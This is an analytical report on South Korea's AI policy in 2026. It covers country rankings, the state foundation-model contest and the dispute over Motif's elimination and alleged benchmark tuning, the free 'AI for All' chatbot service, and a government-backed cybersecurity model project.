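Composite rankings combine measures like these into a single score, which depends on the weight given to each measure, such as patents or investment. Three examples show how those weights affect South Korea's standing.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, ranked South Korea fourth overall in its 2025 index of critical technologies, according to Kwon. The index covers AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology, so it isn't a ranking in AI alone. Because semiconductors are scored separately, South Korea's chip industry counts directly towards its total, and the country does better the more weight that field carries. Fourth place is impressive for an economy that Kwon ranks 14th by size.

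Kwon writes that Stanford HAI's composite AI ranking puts South Korea behind the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and that the country does relatively poorly on talent and open-source software. In 2026 Fierce Network added a "Productive AI Deployment" component to its own index and illustrated the idea with robots, which will favour South Korea in any index that gives them weight.

The ranking of countries on Stanford HAI's figures depends heavily on how the measures are weighted. South Korea, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates can be ranked from 1 to 6 on notable models, private investment, patents per person, net flow of researchers and use of AI by the population. Tied countries get the average of their places, and countries missing from a chart are treated as tied for last. If all five measures count equally, the United Kingdom has the best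 average rank, at 2.4, followed by France at 2.6 and South Korea at 3.2. If models and patents count double, South Korea comes first at 2.6, and the United Kingdom and France tie at 2.7.

Each set of weights suits a different purpose. Someone asking which country could still train its own models if foreign suppliers cut it off has good reason to give models a lot of weight, and will probably put South Korea third in the world. An investor or a researcher looking for a job has better reasons to choose the United Kingdom.

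Of the six countries, the United Kingdom leads on investment, new companies and researchers, and the United Arab Emirates leads by a wide margin on use of AI. France does not lead on any measure but is near the top on investment and use. Canada has almost as many leading researchers as the United Kingdom, but is losing them fastest, according to Zeki's data. Japan's patents attract more citations than South Korea's, but Japan trails South Korea on investment and use. South Korea leads on models, patents, memory chips and robots, which are all things a country makes.

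In the table below, a dash means the source does not list the country. The robot figures come from EconoTimes and Fierce Network, and the rest from Stanford HAI.

| Measure | South Korea | France | United Kingdom | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates | South Korea's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 (revised) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 3rd |
| Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | 1.78 | 4.36 | 5.90 | 4.28 | 1.11 | – | 12th |
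| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 59 | 84 | 172 | 79 | 56 | – | 9th |
| Data centres, 2025 | – | 322 | 523 | 337 | 222 | – | not in the 15 listed |
| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | 14.31 | 0.62 | 0.60 | – | 4.30 | – | 1st |
| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 5,960 | 18,820 | 34,370 | 31,450 | 6,280 | 3,090 | 16th of 21, without China |
| Net flow of authors and inventors, 2025 | −1.75 | 0.08 | 5.17 | −7.08 | 0.00 | 2.58 | joint 13th of 21, without China |
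| Leading makers of high-bandwidth memory | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1st |
| Share of people using AI, late 2025 | 30.7% | 44.0% | 38.9% | 35.0% | – | 64.0% | 18th |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 1,220 | – | – | – | 446 | – | 1st |

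## The second cut and the repeated ranking, August 2026

The four teams still in the state contest released new models in July 2026. On 18 August the science ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had the highest score of the four on the Intelligence Index. Eight days later Artificial Analysis again called South Korea a clear third in AI, and Motif's model was at the top of its Korean list.

### Four new models

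The scores in this table come from version 4.1.1 of the index, which Edaily reported on 13 August.

| Team | Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | about 690 billion | 35 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 |

The two smaller models beat the two larger ones. LG came last, although it had more than tripled the size of its model since January. Lim Woo-hyung, who co-heads LG AI Research, said the gain might look modest but was a necessary step towards a frontier model, according to Park Ji-eun's *K-EXAONE Advances to the Third Round* (2026). Upstage offers a precedent for recovery, since its first large model also disappointed in January and its successor came second in August.

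Motif had the fewest resources. Kan and colleagues report that it had fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million, and that its first pre-trained model, released in June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters. They estimate that the computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million, including experiments. The ministry's prices make that estimate plausible. The ministry expects to pay 40 billion won to rent about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for six months, according to Ahn Se-jun's *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three 'National AI' Teams* (2026). At that price, five months' rental of the 768 B200s that Motif used would have cost about $19 million.

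The cost is low partly because Motif 3 uses only 13.2 billion parameters, or 4% of its total, for each token. Most of its layers contain 384 specialised blocks but use only eight of them per token. *Motif 3* (Lim, Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also describes an attention scheme like the one LG used in January, with three sliding-window layers for every global one.

The state almost certainly supplied Motif's processors. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, puts the government's support in the first half of the year at about 768 B200s, the same number Kan and colleagues give for Motif. In January Motif had no state processors, and its model had 12.7 billion parameters. About five months after joining the contest, it had a model 25 times as large, with the best score in the country. This is better evidence that the contest works than Artificial Analysis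 had in January. But LG and Upstage had access to state processors for longer and scored 16 and 10 points lower, so Motif's own skill must explain much of the result.

### How Motif lost

The second evaluation kept the first round's split of 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts and 25 for users. This time the Intelligence Index accounted for 25 of the benchmark points, and tests by the National Information Society Agency accounted for the other 15. The user points were divided into 15 for specialists and 10 for members of the public, who had not taken part in January.

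At first the ministry published only averages and the gaps between first and last place. On 27 August it released every team's marks, which appear in Choi Hyo-kyung, Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin's *Science Ministry Publishes Detailed Dokpamo Scores* (2026).

| Part | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Average | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40) | 22.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
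| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users (25) | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 4.8 |

Motif scored 4.0 points more than LG on benchmarks, where LG was the weakest team. LG had the top mark from the experts, 2.4 points above Motif's. With the users, Motif was 5.0 points below the top mark and LG only 0.2 below it, a gap of 4.8 between the two. Overall, Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, which took the last qualifying place.

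The user evaluation determined which team the ministry eliminated. Without it, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so the ministry would have eliminated LG. Without the expert review, Motif would still have come last, 0.8 points behind LG. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters on 18 August, before he had published these marks, that no single part had been decisive.

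Ryu was right, more narrowly, that the public's votes did not change the outcome. About 1,400 people applied to be judges, the ministry drew 200 at random, and 185 completed the evaluation. Motif still trails LG by 1.3 points if their marks are removed, and by 0.3 points if only the specialists' marks are removed. Motif was therefore eliminated only because both groups of users preferred the other models by a wide margin.

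### Whether the marks shrank Motif's lead

Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to 4 points in the contest, according to *Motif Objects to Its Elimination* (Kim Dong-won, 2026). The ministry had multiplied each index score by 0.25, so a model needed a score of 100 to earn all 25 points, but the best model in the world had 63. The four Korean models therefore competed for about 4 of those points.

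Other conversions would have been just as defensible. If the ministry had given 25 points to the best Korean model and marked the others in proportion, Motif would have finished third with about 78.9 points and LG last with about 77.6. If it had given 25 points for matching the best model in the world, Motif would have stayed last, but by less than a point. The second method is closest to the contest's original target, a percentage of leading foreign models' performance.

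Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defends the smaller gap in *Is Motif's Objection to the Dokpamo Evaluation Justified?* (2026). He argues that nobody knows exactly what a difference of 16 index points means, so giving it great weight would be a mistake. He cites Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who finds the index useful for rough comparisons but considers the meaning of individual gaps unclear. Kan and colleagues, by contrast, report that in their experience a difference of ten points or more has almost always meant a step change in what a model can do.

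The difference between 47 and 31 is probably real, since even a generous allowance for error would not close it. Edaily reported that Motif led on six of the nine tests, so its total did not depend on one unusual result. But Motif's complaint is weaker than it first appears, because the other parts of the evaluation also produced small gaps. The gap between the teams was about 16% of the available points on the index, 7% in the expert review, about 5% on the state agency's tests and 20% in the users' scores. After the conversion, the index had more influence on the result than the expert review, although the review was nominally worth ten points more.

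### SemiAnalysis's criticism and the ministry's defence

Kan and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, were "shocked" that the ministry had cut Motif, the strongest team on benchmarks. They accept that Motif's score might be inflated and that the team might not have deserved first place, but call last place "baffling". They object most to the secrecy of the other two parts of the evaluation. The ministry has not said which tasks the users tried or how they judged the results. The users also knew whose model they were testing, and may have trusted SK Telecom and LG more because the names were familiar.

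The experts graded categories such as "development strategy", "future plans" and "ecosystem impact". Kan and colleagues think some of these favour large companies, which can spread a model through their customers and subsidiaries. They also heard that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. That would be an odd reason to lower the company's score, since the contest requires teams to publish their technical components, and Motif had released its model under a licence that lets anyone in the world use it.

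Upstage's result suggests that the experts did not simply prefer large companies, since they gave Upstage, also a start-up, 29.1 points, 0.4 less than LG. But Upstage had partners that Motif lacked. Lee Gyu-lee reports that the ministry praised Upstage for putting its model into the internet portal Daum and working with the chip designer FuriosaAI. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial services and its results in mathematics and Korean, and LG for reliability and risk management. The experts seem to have rewarded companies that had a way to reach customers, which large companies usually have and new research companies usually lack.

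Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, defended that by saying that the ability to build a model may differ from the ability to put it to use, Kim Dong-won reported. The contest exists to produce models that Korean companies and citizens will use, so their reactions are a legitimate part of the test. Kim Kyung-man also pointed to the separate tests of Korean, safety and reliability. This second argument is weak, because Motif came last on the state agency's tests but was only 0.7 points behind the leader, far too little to explain its elimination.

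The ministry has a better case on procedure. According to Seo Hyo-bin's *Bae Kyung-hoon: Dokpamo Evaluation to Be Reconsidered* (2026), the ministry raised the weight of usability in the expert evaluation from 10 to 15 points, agreed the change with the teams and announced it in advance. The ministry also says no team objected when it sent out the final rules. Motif therefore knew before the evaluation that usability would count for more, though it could not have known how the judges would assess usability.

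Several outside critics wanted better measurement of usability, not less. Lee Seung-hyun thinks ten experts are too few to decide 35 points and would count how often each model completes set tasks. According to Seo Hyo-bin's *How to Run the Third Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026), Park Seung-hee, vice-president of the data company Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that a user's impression also depends on the website and tools around a model. A small company with a good model and a poor website could easily lose five points that way, and the published marks do not show whether Motif did.

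### The objection

Motif accepted the result, then reversed itself nine days later, according to Yoo Seon-hee's *Motif Reverses Itself Nine Days After Accepting the Result* (2026). On 27 August it formally asked for the full marks, the criteria and a new review, and said it would not take part in the third round whatever the answer. The ministry had hesitated to publish low marks for fear of stigmatising companies, but the other teams agreed to publication and the marks came out the same evening.

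Motif then questioned how the ministry had chosen and instructed the experts. Jang Yu-mi and colleagues quote an employee of a rival company, who complained that Motif had asked for the marks and, once it got them, found something else to criticize. An employee of a second rival said that naming the experts would bar them from future panels, in a country with few qualified people. An employee of a third company partly sided with Motif, because the published marks did not show how the experts had arrived at them. Kim Hyun-ah's *The Dokpamo Scores Are Public, but Not the Reasons* (2026) made the same criticism.

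On 10 September, Motif received only the word "dismissed" in reply to its six-page statement, according to Edaily's *Six-Page Statement, One-Line Answer* (2026). Kim Dong-won reported that the ministry said it would explain its reasoning to the company separately. Kim Kyung-man had said beforehand that the review would concentrate on errors of procedure and form. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that the experts' marks were right.

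### The accusation of benchmark tuning

Motif faced its own accusation, of benchmark tuning, which the Korean press calls "benchmaxxing". This means fitting a model to known tests so that its scores overstate its general ability. AfterQuery, an American company, finds weak points in a model's test results and sells data and training methods to improve them. It approached several contest teams in July, around the time of a large machine learning conference in South Korea. It later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3, Seo Hyo-bin reported.

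AfterQuery advertised Motif 3's results on four tests. Two of them, the banking support test and Terminal-Bench 2.1, were in the version of the index that the ministry used, and a third had been in an earlier version. Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, said the company had bought data on many kinds of agent tasks because a useful model has to perform them, and argued that the model's scores would naturally rise if it got better at such tasks. Critics asked Motif to publish its scores from before and after it used the data. That would be the most direct way to settle the dispute, though the comparison would be less conclusive if the data also improved the model's general ability.

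Artificial Analysis answered questions about the dispute by email on 14 August, according to Kim Mi-jeong's *Artificial Analysis Responds to the Dokpamo 'Benchmaxxing' Dispute* (2026). It said that using benchmarks to find and fix a model's weaknesses is a normal part of development, but warned against optimising so heavily for particular tests that only the score improves. To guard against this, it said, it examines models' answers, reasoning, action logs and score patterns for signs of tuning, includes tests of its own, and regularly changes the tests, weights and grading. It did not disclose whether it had ever caught a developer over-optimising in this way, or whether it would remove a score if it did.

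The ministry then asked Artificial Analysis to look into the suspicion. The company replied that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the issue out of the marking. This clears Motif of the crudest form of cheating, memorising the answers, but it is much weaker evidence against practice on similar questions. A person in the industry told Seo Hyo-bin, in *Ministry Considers Changes to Third Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026), that Artificial Analysis receives only the model's output and so cannot know what it was trained on.

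The accusation can also be judged by Motif's own figures. In *Motif 3*, the model's download page, Motif Technologies compares the model with five Chinese ones.

| Test | In the index used by the ministry | Motif 3 | Range of the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking support | yes | 35.3 | 12.0–30.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | yes | 74.9 | 61.8–75.0 |
| ITBench (public questions) | no | 51.5 | 31.2–42.5 |
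| SWE-bench Verified | no | 76.2 | 75.0–80.4 |
| SciCode | yes | 40.6 | 43.8–53.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | yes | 83.4 | 86.8–92.9 |

Motif 3 does unusually well on tasks that require tools and comes last on scientific programming and science questions. Training only for the index might produce this pattern, because agentic tasks had the largest weight. But Motif 3 also has the best result on ITBench, which tests agents on computer operations and was not in the index. That supports Lim's claim that the data made the model a better agent in general.

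The possible effect on the total is also limited. The banking test counted for 14% of the index. If Motif 3 had scored the Chinese average of 18.9 on it, its total would have been 2.3 points lower. An average result on Terminal-Bench would have lowered it by about one more point, assuming the two coding tests had equal weights. Motif would still have scored about 44, seven points ahead of Upstage's contest model. The data may have helped on other tests too, so the full effect could be larger, but AfterQuery's two advertised successes cannot explain most of Motif's lead.

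The user evaluation is the best remaining evidence for the critics, since a model strong across so many tasks should not have done so badly with users. Tuning would explain the poor result, but so would weaker conversation in Korean, an awkward website or a preference for familiar companies.

### The post of 26 August

On 26 August Artificial Analysis wrote on X that South Korea had "once again" secured clear third place. It attributed this to the country's talent, public investment and the contest's incentives, according to Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *AAII*. Artificial Analysis also cited Trillion Labs and KT, which were developing models outside the contest, as evidence that the country had more depth than a year earlier.

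| Developer | Best listed model | Score | Share of the top score | Status in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 75% | eliminated on 18 August |
| Upstage | Solar Pro 4 | 42 | 67% | in the third round |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 56% | in the third round |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 49% | in the third round |

The top score in the world was 63. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* attributes it to Claude Opus 4.6, but on 6 August Artificial Analysis had named Claude Opus 5 as the leader with that score. Money Today is almost certainly mistaken, because Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than 4.6, had scored only 56 in June.

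Upstage's score also seems to vary between sources because they count different Upstage models. Kan and colleagues put Motif 3 ten points ahead of Solar Open 2, Upstage's contest entry, which scored 37. The post puts Motif 3 five points ahead of Solar Pro 4, which scored 42. Both scores are correct, but 37 is the relevant one for comparing the contest teams.

The evidence for a clear third place was stronger in August than in January, when South Korea's best score depended on LG alone. Motif 3 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 were now the two highest-scoring models from outside the United States and China, so South Korea would have been third even without Motif. But neither Korean account of the post gives the best score from a fourth country, so the size of South Korea's lead remains unclear.

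Ryu had already said on 18 August, the day he announced that Motif was leaving the contest, that the gap between the contest models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round. The January and August scores come from different versions of the index, so they can only be compared roughly. The best Korean model had 63% of the top score in January, when it was LG's, and 75% in August, when it was Motif's. This rise came even though the June revision had widened the gap between a leading closed American model and an open-weight Chinese one, so Motif's progress is probably real. But Ryu's claim did not hold for LG, the first round's winner, which fell from 63% to 49%.

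Officials welcomed the ranking more cautiously than they had in January. Lim Moon-young, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party and a former vice-chair of the national AI strategy council, said that the index was not the whole story and that the country was only beginning to bring AI into manufacturing and daily life. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the country still had a long way to go before it could be satisfied, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*. He added that the contest was meant to build an ecosystem of several strong companies rather than one national champion. That aim is hard to reconcile with the contest's design, which ends public support for all but two entrants.

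Days before he returned to government, Ha Jung-woo called for support to go to the most innovative companies "regardless of size". He did not mention the ministry's decision, but Motif was the obvious example of a company this principle would have protected.

### Whether South Korea passed the United States

Ha also said that South Korea had overtaken the United States in open-weight models and now ranked second. This was true in late August if one compares each country's best model. Kan and colleagues name Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as the two best American open-weight models. South Korea's Motif 3 scored higher than both, and they call Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China.

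However, the statement that pleased Ha rests on one model, made by the company that the ministry had just eliminated. The next Korean model known to be open-weight, Solar Open 2, scored ten points lower. The statement also leaves out closed models, which the leading American developers concentrate on. Among all models, the United States led South Korea by 16 points.

China was also well ahead. On 17 August Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, listed two open-weight Chinese models with 53 points, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 with 27 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Motif 3's total. Kan and colleagues are impressed by how cheaply Motif trained its model, but Alibaba's much smaller model did better on the same index.

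Second place may not have lasted. Artificial Analysis reported on 20 November that Thinking Machines had released a new open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini. American companies with far more money than Motif could probably retake the lead whenever they chose to release a better open model, because the United States had good models but few open ones.

### A judge in the contest and of the contest

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index supplied a quarter of the marks in the second round, and the company then credited the contest with helping to make South Korea third. The government had asked the company to test the models, according to Edaily's *Artificial Analysis Scores to Be Published on the 13th* (2026). Artificial Analysis was therefore praising a policy in which it had a role, and its best-known product gains standing when a government uses it.

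The effect on the teams may matter more. Once public money depends on a test, developers have a reason to prepare for it. French and Canadian developers also like good scores, but their governments did not attach 25 points to the result. Korean models could therefore rise in the country ranking without getting better at anything outside the index. Lee Seung-hyun makes the general point that a measure becomes a target instead of a tool for observation once marks are attached to it. He adds that the ministry fixed the index's weight in advance, even though Artificial Analysis keeps changing its tests to prevent the index from becoming a target.

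The ranking still has some value. Artificial Analysis had put South Korea third in January, before the index counted in the contest. Solar Pro 4 was not a contest entry, yet among models from outside the United States and China only Motif 3 scored higher. The ministry kept the team with the lowest score and dropped the one with the highest, so the index clearly did not determine the winners. The scores are fairly good evidence that Korean models had improved. The company's praise for the contest is weaker evidence, because it cannot show how the same developers would have done without a contest.

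Later versions of the index rely much more on private tests, so they are a better check on whether preparing for the tests inflated the Korean scores. If Motif 3 kept its lead over the other Korean models when most of the questions were private, the suspicion of tuning would be much weaker.

Two of the surviving teams wanted the ministry to reconsider the weights for the third round, and one of them argued that even a fairly small model can raise its score by focusing on particular benchmarks. The warning is fair, but it also serves the teams' interests, since all three survivors had scored well below Motif on the index. Lee proposed using the index only as a pass mark or giving it 20 to 30% of the total. Its 25 points already fall within that range, so his proposal would change less than it seems to. Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, preferred a wider set of tests,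 arguing that a good model does well wherever it is tested.

An employee of another contest company warned Jang Yu-mi and her colleagues that cutting the benchmarks' share would automatically give more power to the experts and users, whose marks were already harder to explain. This is the strongest objection to lowering the index's weight without making other changes. Developers can prepare for an index, but its method is at least public, while the experts' 35 points came with no published reasons.

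The ministry had not settled the new scoring when it announced the second cut. Kim Kyung-man later said the ministry would work with the three remaining teams to set a "moving target", because agents, difficult reasoning and coding had advanced so quickly during the second round. Two winners are to be chosen in the last evaluation in early 2027, according to Lee Na-yeon.

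## Bringing the models into industry and daily life during 2026

At the time of the January ranking, Ha Jung-woo planned to spread AI through South Korea's factories and wider economy. By early December the government had chosen companies and set budgets for two projects that would use the contest's models, but neither had reached the public. AI for All, a free chatbot service, was due to open on 15 December, and a Korean cybersecurity model was due for its first review in February 2027.

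### AI for All

The science ministry wants everyone in South Korea to have unlimited free access to AI built on Korean models. On 28 August it chose three of six applicants to run separate services, according to Nam Hyun-woo (2026) in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao each lead a group of companies. Each service must offer a general chatbot and agents for particular jobs, and each operator must use other developers' models alongside its own.

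| Operator | Main ways to reach users | Own model | Models from other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | phone calls and text messages | A.X K2 | Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | the Daum portal, internet TV, shopping and property sites | Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro | Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 |
| Kakao | the KakaoTalk messenger | Kanana | EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 |

All four models from the contest's second round are in the table, so AI for All is the most direct way for the ranked models to reach ordinary users. KT and Kakao, which the ministry turned down for the contest in August 2025, now lead two of the three services.

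SK Telecom and KT also planned to use Motif 3, which the ministry had eliminated from the contest ten days earlier after poor marks from users. Their choice is only mild evidence that the model is more useful than those marks suggest, because the rules required them to use a Korean model made by another company, and there were few good ones.

The operators differ most in how people will reach the service. Seo Hyo-bin's *Three Companies, Three Approaches to 'AI for All'* (2026) describes SK Telecom's plan to let people call or text the AI without installing an app, which should help older users. The AI would also phone restaurants and offices for users when those places have no online booking system it can use. KT is putting its assistant inside partners' websites, so someone looking for a flat on the property site Zigbang can ask it questions. Kakao is relying on its messenger, which has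 about 48 million users.

Naver stayed out of AI for All, telling Nam that it had considered joining but preferred to concentrate on its existing AI business. It was reportedly worried about the tight schedule and having to use competitors' models, and it already offers its own free AI services. Without Naver, many Koreans will not come across AI for All on the search engine they normally use.

### From announcement to launch

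In September the ministry said people would be able to ask AI agents to make reservations and payments, as Nam Hyun-woo reported in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). The first version will probably do less. Choi Hye-rim and Yoon Hong-jip wrote on 26 November in *Three Firms Compete on AI Assistants by Phone, Portal and KakaoTalk* (2026) that the operators would begin with general chatbots and connect specialised agents from 2027, partly because of concern about what agents might do wrong.

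The three groups began a closed test on 16 October, according to Yoo Seon-hee's *SKT, KT and Kakao Begin 'AI for All' Beta* (2026). Ahn Se-jun's *Seventeen Companies of the KT Consortium Meet* (2026) reported that KT's early version would answer questions about topics such as the weather, shares and well-known people, which commercial chatbots have done for years. At the consortium's meeting, Lee Geon-soo, the head of Daum, called the schedule very tight but thought the work up to the beta had gone well.

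On 2 December the operators were still doing final reviews, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had told the Cabinet the day before that the services would include agents connected to government systems. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to add agents in 2027, unless a few simple ones are ready for the launch.

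According to Nam, the operators share 512 Nvidia B200 processors from the government this year. Seo says each operator gets 512, which would be three times as many in total. If Nam's figure is right and each operator reaches its target of 5 million monthly users, there will be one government processor for about 29,000 users. The operators can add their own processors, but "unlimited" access would be expensive if people used it heavily.

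For 2027 the government has earmarked 250 billion won, about $170 million. Kim Kyung-man of the science ministry explained the division in Ahn Se-jun's *Will 'AI for All' Be Tied Together?* (2026):

| Purpose | Amount (billion won) |
|---|---|
| Renting about 2,000 B200 processors | 170 |
| Direct support, 10 billion for each operator | 30 |
| Expanding the range of AI agents | 50 |

Spread over 15 million users, the total is about 17,000 won ($11) per person for the year. That is a modest price for a public service if people find it useful, but the service would be a poor use of 2,000 scarce processors if most users already had a chatbot they preferred.

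### Government services and the Daum portal

A Korean assistant could have an advantage over ChatGPT in dealing with the Korean government. SK Telecom is developing a link to Government24, the government's online document service, and to the identity-checking service PASS, so that people can obtain 83 kinds of certificate through the AI. KT wants to tell users about benefits they qualify for before they ask. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which helps run the project, plans to add agents in 2027 for public benefits and high-speed train bookings.

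These uses need access to government data, which was still unsettled three weeks before the launch. Choi and Yoon reported that the ministry was still consulting other departments about connecting public data, while NIPA was discussing privacy and safety measures with the operators. This caution is sensible because an agent that files the wrong application using someone's identity can do lasting harm, beyond the time lost when a chatbot misstates the rules for a benefit.

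The departments' cooperation may matter more than the quality of the models. A model that scores 35 on the Intelligence Index and has permission to issue certificates will be more useful for issuing them than one that scores 60 but lacks permission. The government could in principle give the same access to a foreign company, so the advantage comes as much from policy and trust over personal data as from Korean technology.

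Upstage has the clearest plan of the three remaining contest teams for reaching the public. *LG, SKT and Upstage Clear the Second Hurdle* (Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reports that in August the company said it would improve its model for everyday use through Daum and other partners, and add more Asian languages to expand abroad. Daum also belongs to KT's AI for All group, and SK Telecom plans to use Upstage's Solar Open 2. Upstage's models should therefore appear in two of the three services, which is a wide reach for a start-up without a telephone network or a messenger.

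### The fear of losing American models

The cybersecurity project followed the June US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Park Chan-kyong (2026) writes in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* that the restrictions were brief but exposed the danger of depending on foreign technology for national defence. On 16 July, Bae presented President Lee Jae-myung with a plan for a Korean security model within the year.

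Bae expected such restrictions to become more common. Four days later, he said in Lee Gyu-lee's *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026) that frontier models were "almost like nuclear weapons". He argued that the United States had already moved from promoting open models towards closed ones, and that China might eventually do the same.

Foreign security companies work with OpenAI and Anthropic and use the newest models to develop products and look for weaknesses, but their Korean competitors struggle to get the same access, according to Park Jin-hyung's *Security AI Must Prove Its Performance* (2026). Public bodies and some companies in Korea also restrict foreign AI because they do not want sensitive security data to leave the country.

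These worries are reasonable, but addressing them does not always require a model made in South Korea. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on a closed network, where no data leaves the building and no foreign government can switch it off. Chinese open-weight models were also stronger than Korean ones in August. The case for a Korean model rests on Bae's expectation that new open releases may stop, and on how far a government can trust a foreign model, perhaps one from China, to protect its power stations.

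Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, made a related criticism in Park Jin-hyung's report. He wanted the government to decide whether its goal was to use Korean foundation models or to build a security AI that could compete with the world's best. For the latter, he argued, it should not restrict developers to particular Korean models. Others in the field wanted tests against existing commercial models under identical conditions, including a comparison of false alarm rates.

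### Two bids for the security model

The ministry offered one group of companies 256 B200 processors for ten months, according to Choi Hyo-kyung's *LG CNS Enters the Cybersecurity AI Contest* (2026). The group would train a model on security data, and Korean companies could then use the model to find software weaknesses and respond to attacks. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and LG CNS (LG's computer services company) each prepared a bid.

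The three bids became two on 26 August, the last day for applications. Choi Hyo-kyung's *Two-Way Race for Security AI* (2026) reports that LG CNS joined Naver, bringing LG AI Research with it, and that SK Telecom recruited Upstage. Seo Hyo-bin's *SKT and Upstage Join Forces on Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that SK Telecom's group included nine security companies, among them AhnLab, and proposed that two universities check the model independently of its developers.

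Naver's group won the government-backed cybersecurity AI project on 3 September. The ministry praised the group's broad partnership, technology and development strategy, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Eight months earlier, the same ministry had eliminated Naver from another contest for using Alibaba's weights. The decisions are compatible because Naver plans to train its security model from scratch. The win also supports Naver's claim that its elimination had little to do with its ability.

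Selection by Intelligence Index score would have favoured the losers, since SK Telecom's and Upstage's contest models had both outscored LG's in August. Naver's group had strengths that the index does not measure, above all processors and data. Naver is using 4,000 of its own B200s, worth about 200 billion won, according to Jang Yu-mi's interview *Naver Puts 200 Billion Won into Security AI* (2026). LG is adding 256 Nvidia H200s, an older type. The state's 256 processors are therefore about 6% of the total. The state's processors probably made K-EXAONE possible in the foundation model contest, but here they are a small supplement to what a large company already owned.

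The group is developing two models in parallel, with Naver's HyperCLOVA X concentrating on defence and LG's EXAONE on attack. EXAONE looks for a weakness and works out how to exploit it, HyperCLOVA X tries to detect and block the attack, and the developers repeat the exercise to improve both. Naver also wants to train its model on records of how human experts solved problems, including their failed attempts, which are hard to find on the internet.

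Some of the talk around the project is more ambitious than the companies' targets. Jiran Security, a member of the group, told Kim Ki-chan in *Security Firms Say Roles Are Not Yet Assigned* (2026) that the aim was a "K-Mythos" on the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's security models. LG's stated target for its attack model is at least 80% of the performance of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a hacking test called CyberGym. A model that only just met this target would be weaker at the task than one Korean companies could download for free. The foundation model contest had asked for 95% of a leading model's performance.

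Sung Nak-ho, who leads Naver Cloud's AI technology, answered doubts about the models' size by telling Jang that specialised models had matched much larger ones before. He said Naver would give up some ability in general science and mathematics for better security work. This is plausible, since much of what the Intelligence Index tests has little to do with stopping intruders.

### What the security project has delivered

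By September the group had collected about 830 terabytes of raw security data, and Naver had started training before the project formally began, according to Kim Dong-won's *Naver Cloud Chosen for Government Security AI* (2026). Naver told Jang that it would have a model of about 300 billion parameters ready for the government's review in February 2027. The state will provide processors for five months, and for another five only if the review goes well. The group ultimately aims to build a model of 700 billion parameters and release it for commercial use.

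Bae had promised in July to deploy a security model in the public sector before the end of 2026, but on Naver's timetable that will not happen. Bae had assumed that developers would fine-tune existing Korean models, which is much faster than training a new one. LG originally bid to fine-tune EXAONE, so an early version of the attack model could still appear sooner.

Lee Yong-jun, a professor of hacking and security at Far East University, regretted that the project had started so late and feared that American developers would increase their lead while it ran. He still thought that a Korean model could specialise in the state-backed hackers who target South Korea, including North Korean ones, and in protecting industries such as semiconductors. That advantage would depend on the data, and the group's members include the companies and agencies that hold much of it.

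The government has also secured 50 billion won to prepare for training security AI and plans another 125 billion for 2027, including 70 billion to help small companies deal with AI-enabled attacks. Small companies might benefit from that money before the Korean model is finished, particularly if the government lets them spend it on whichever tools work best.

### Factories and other industrial uses

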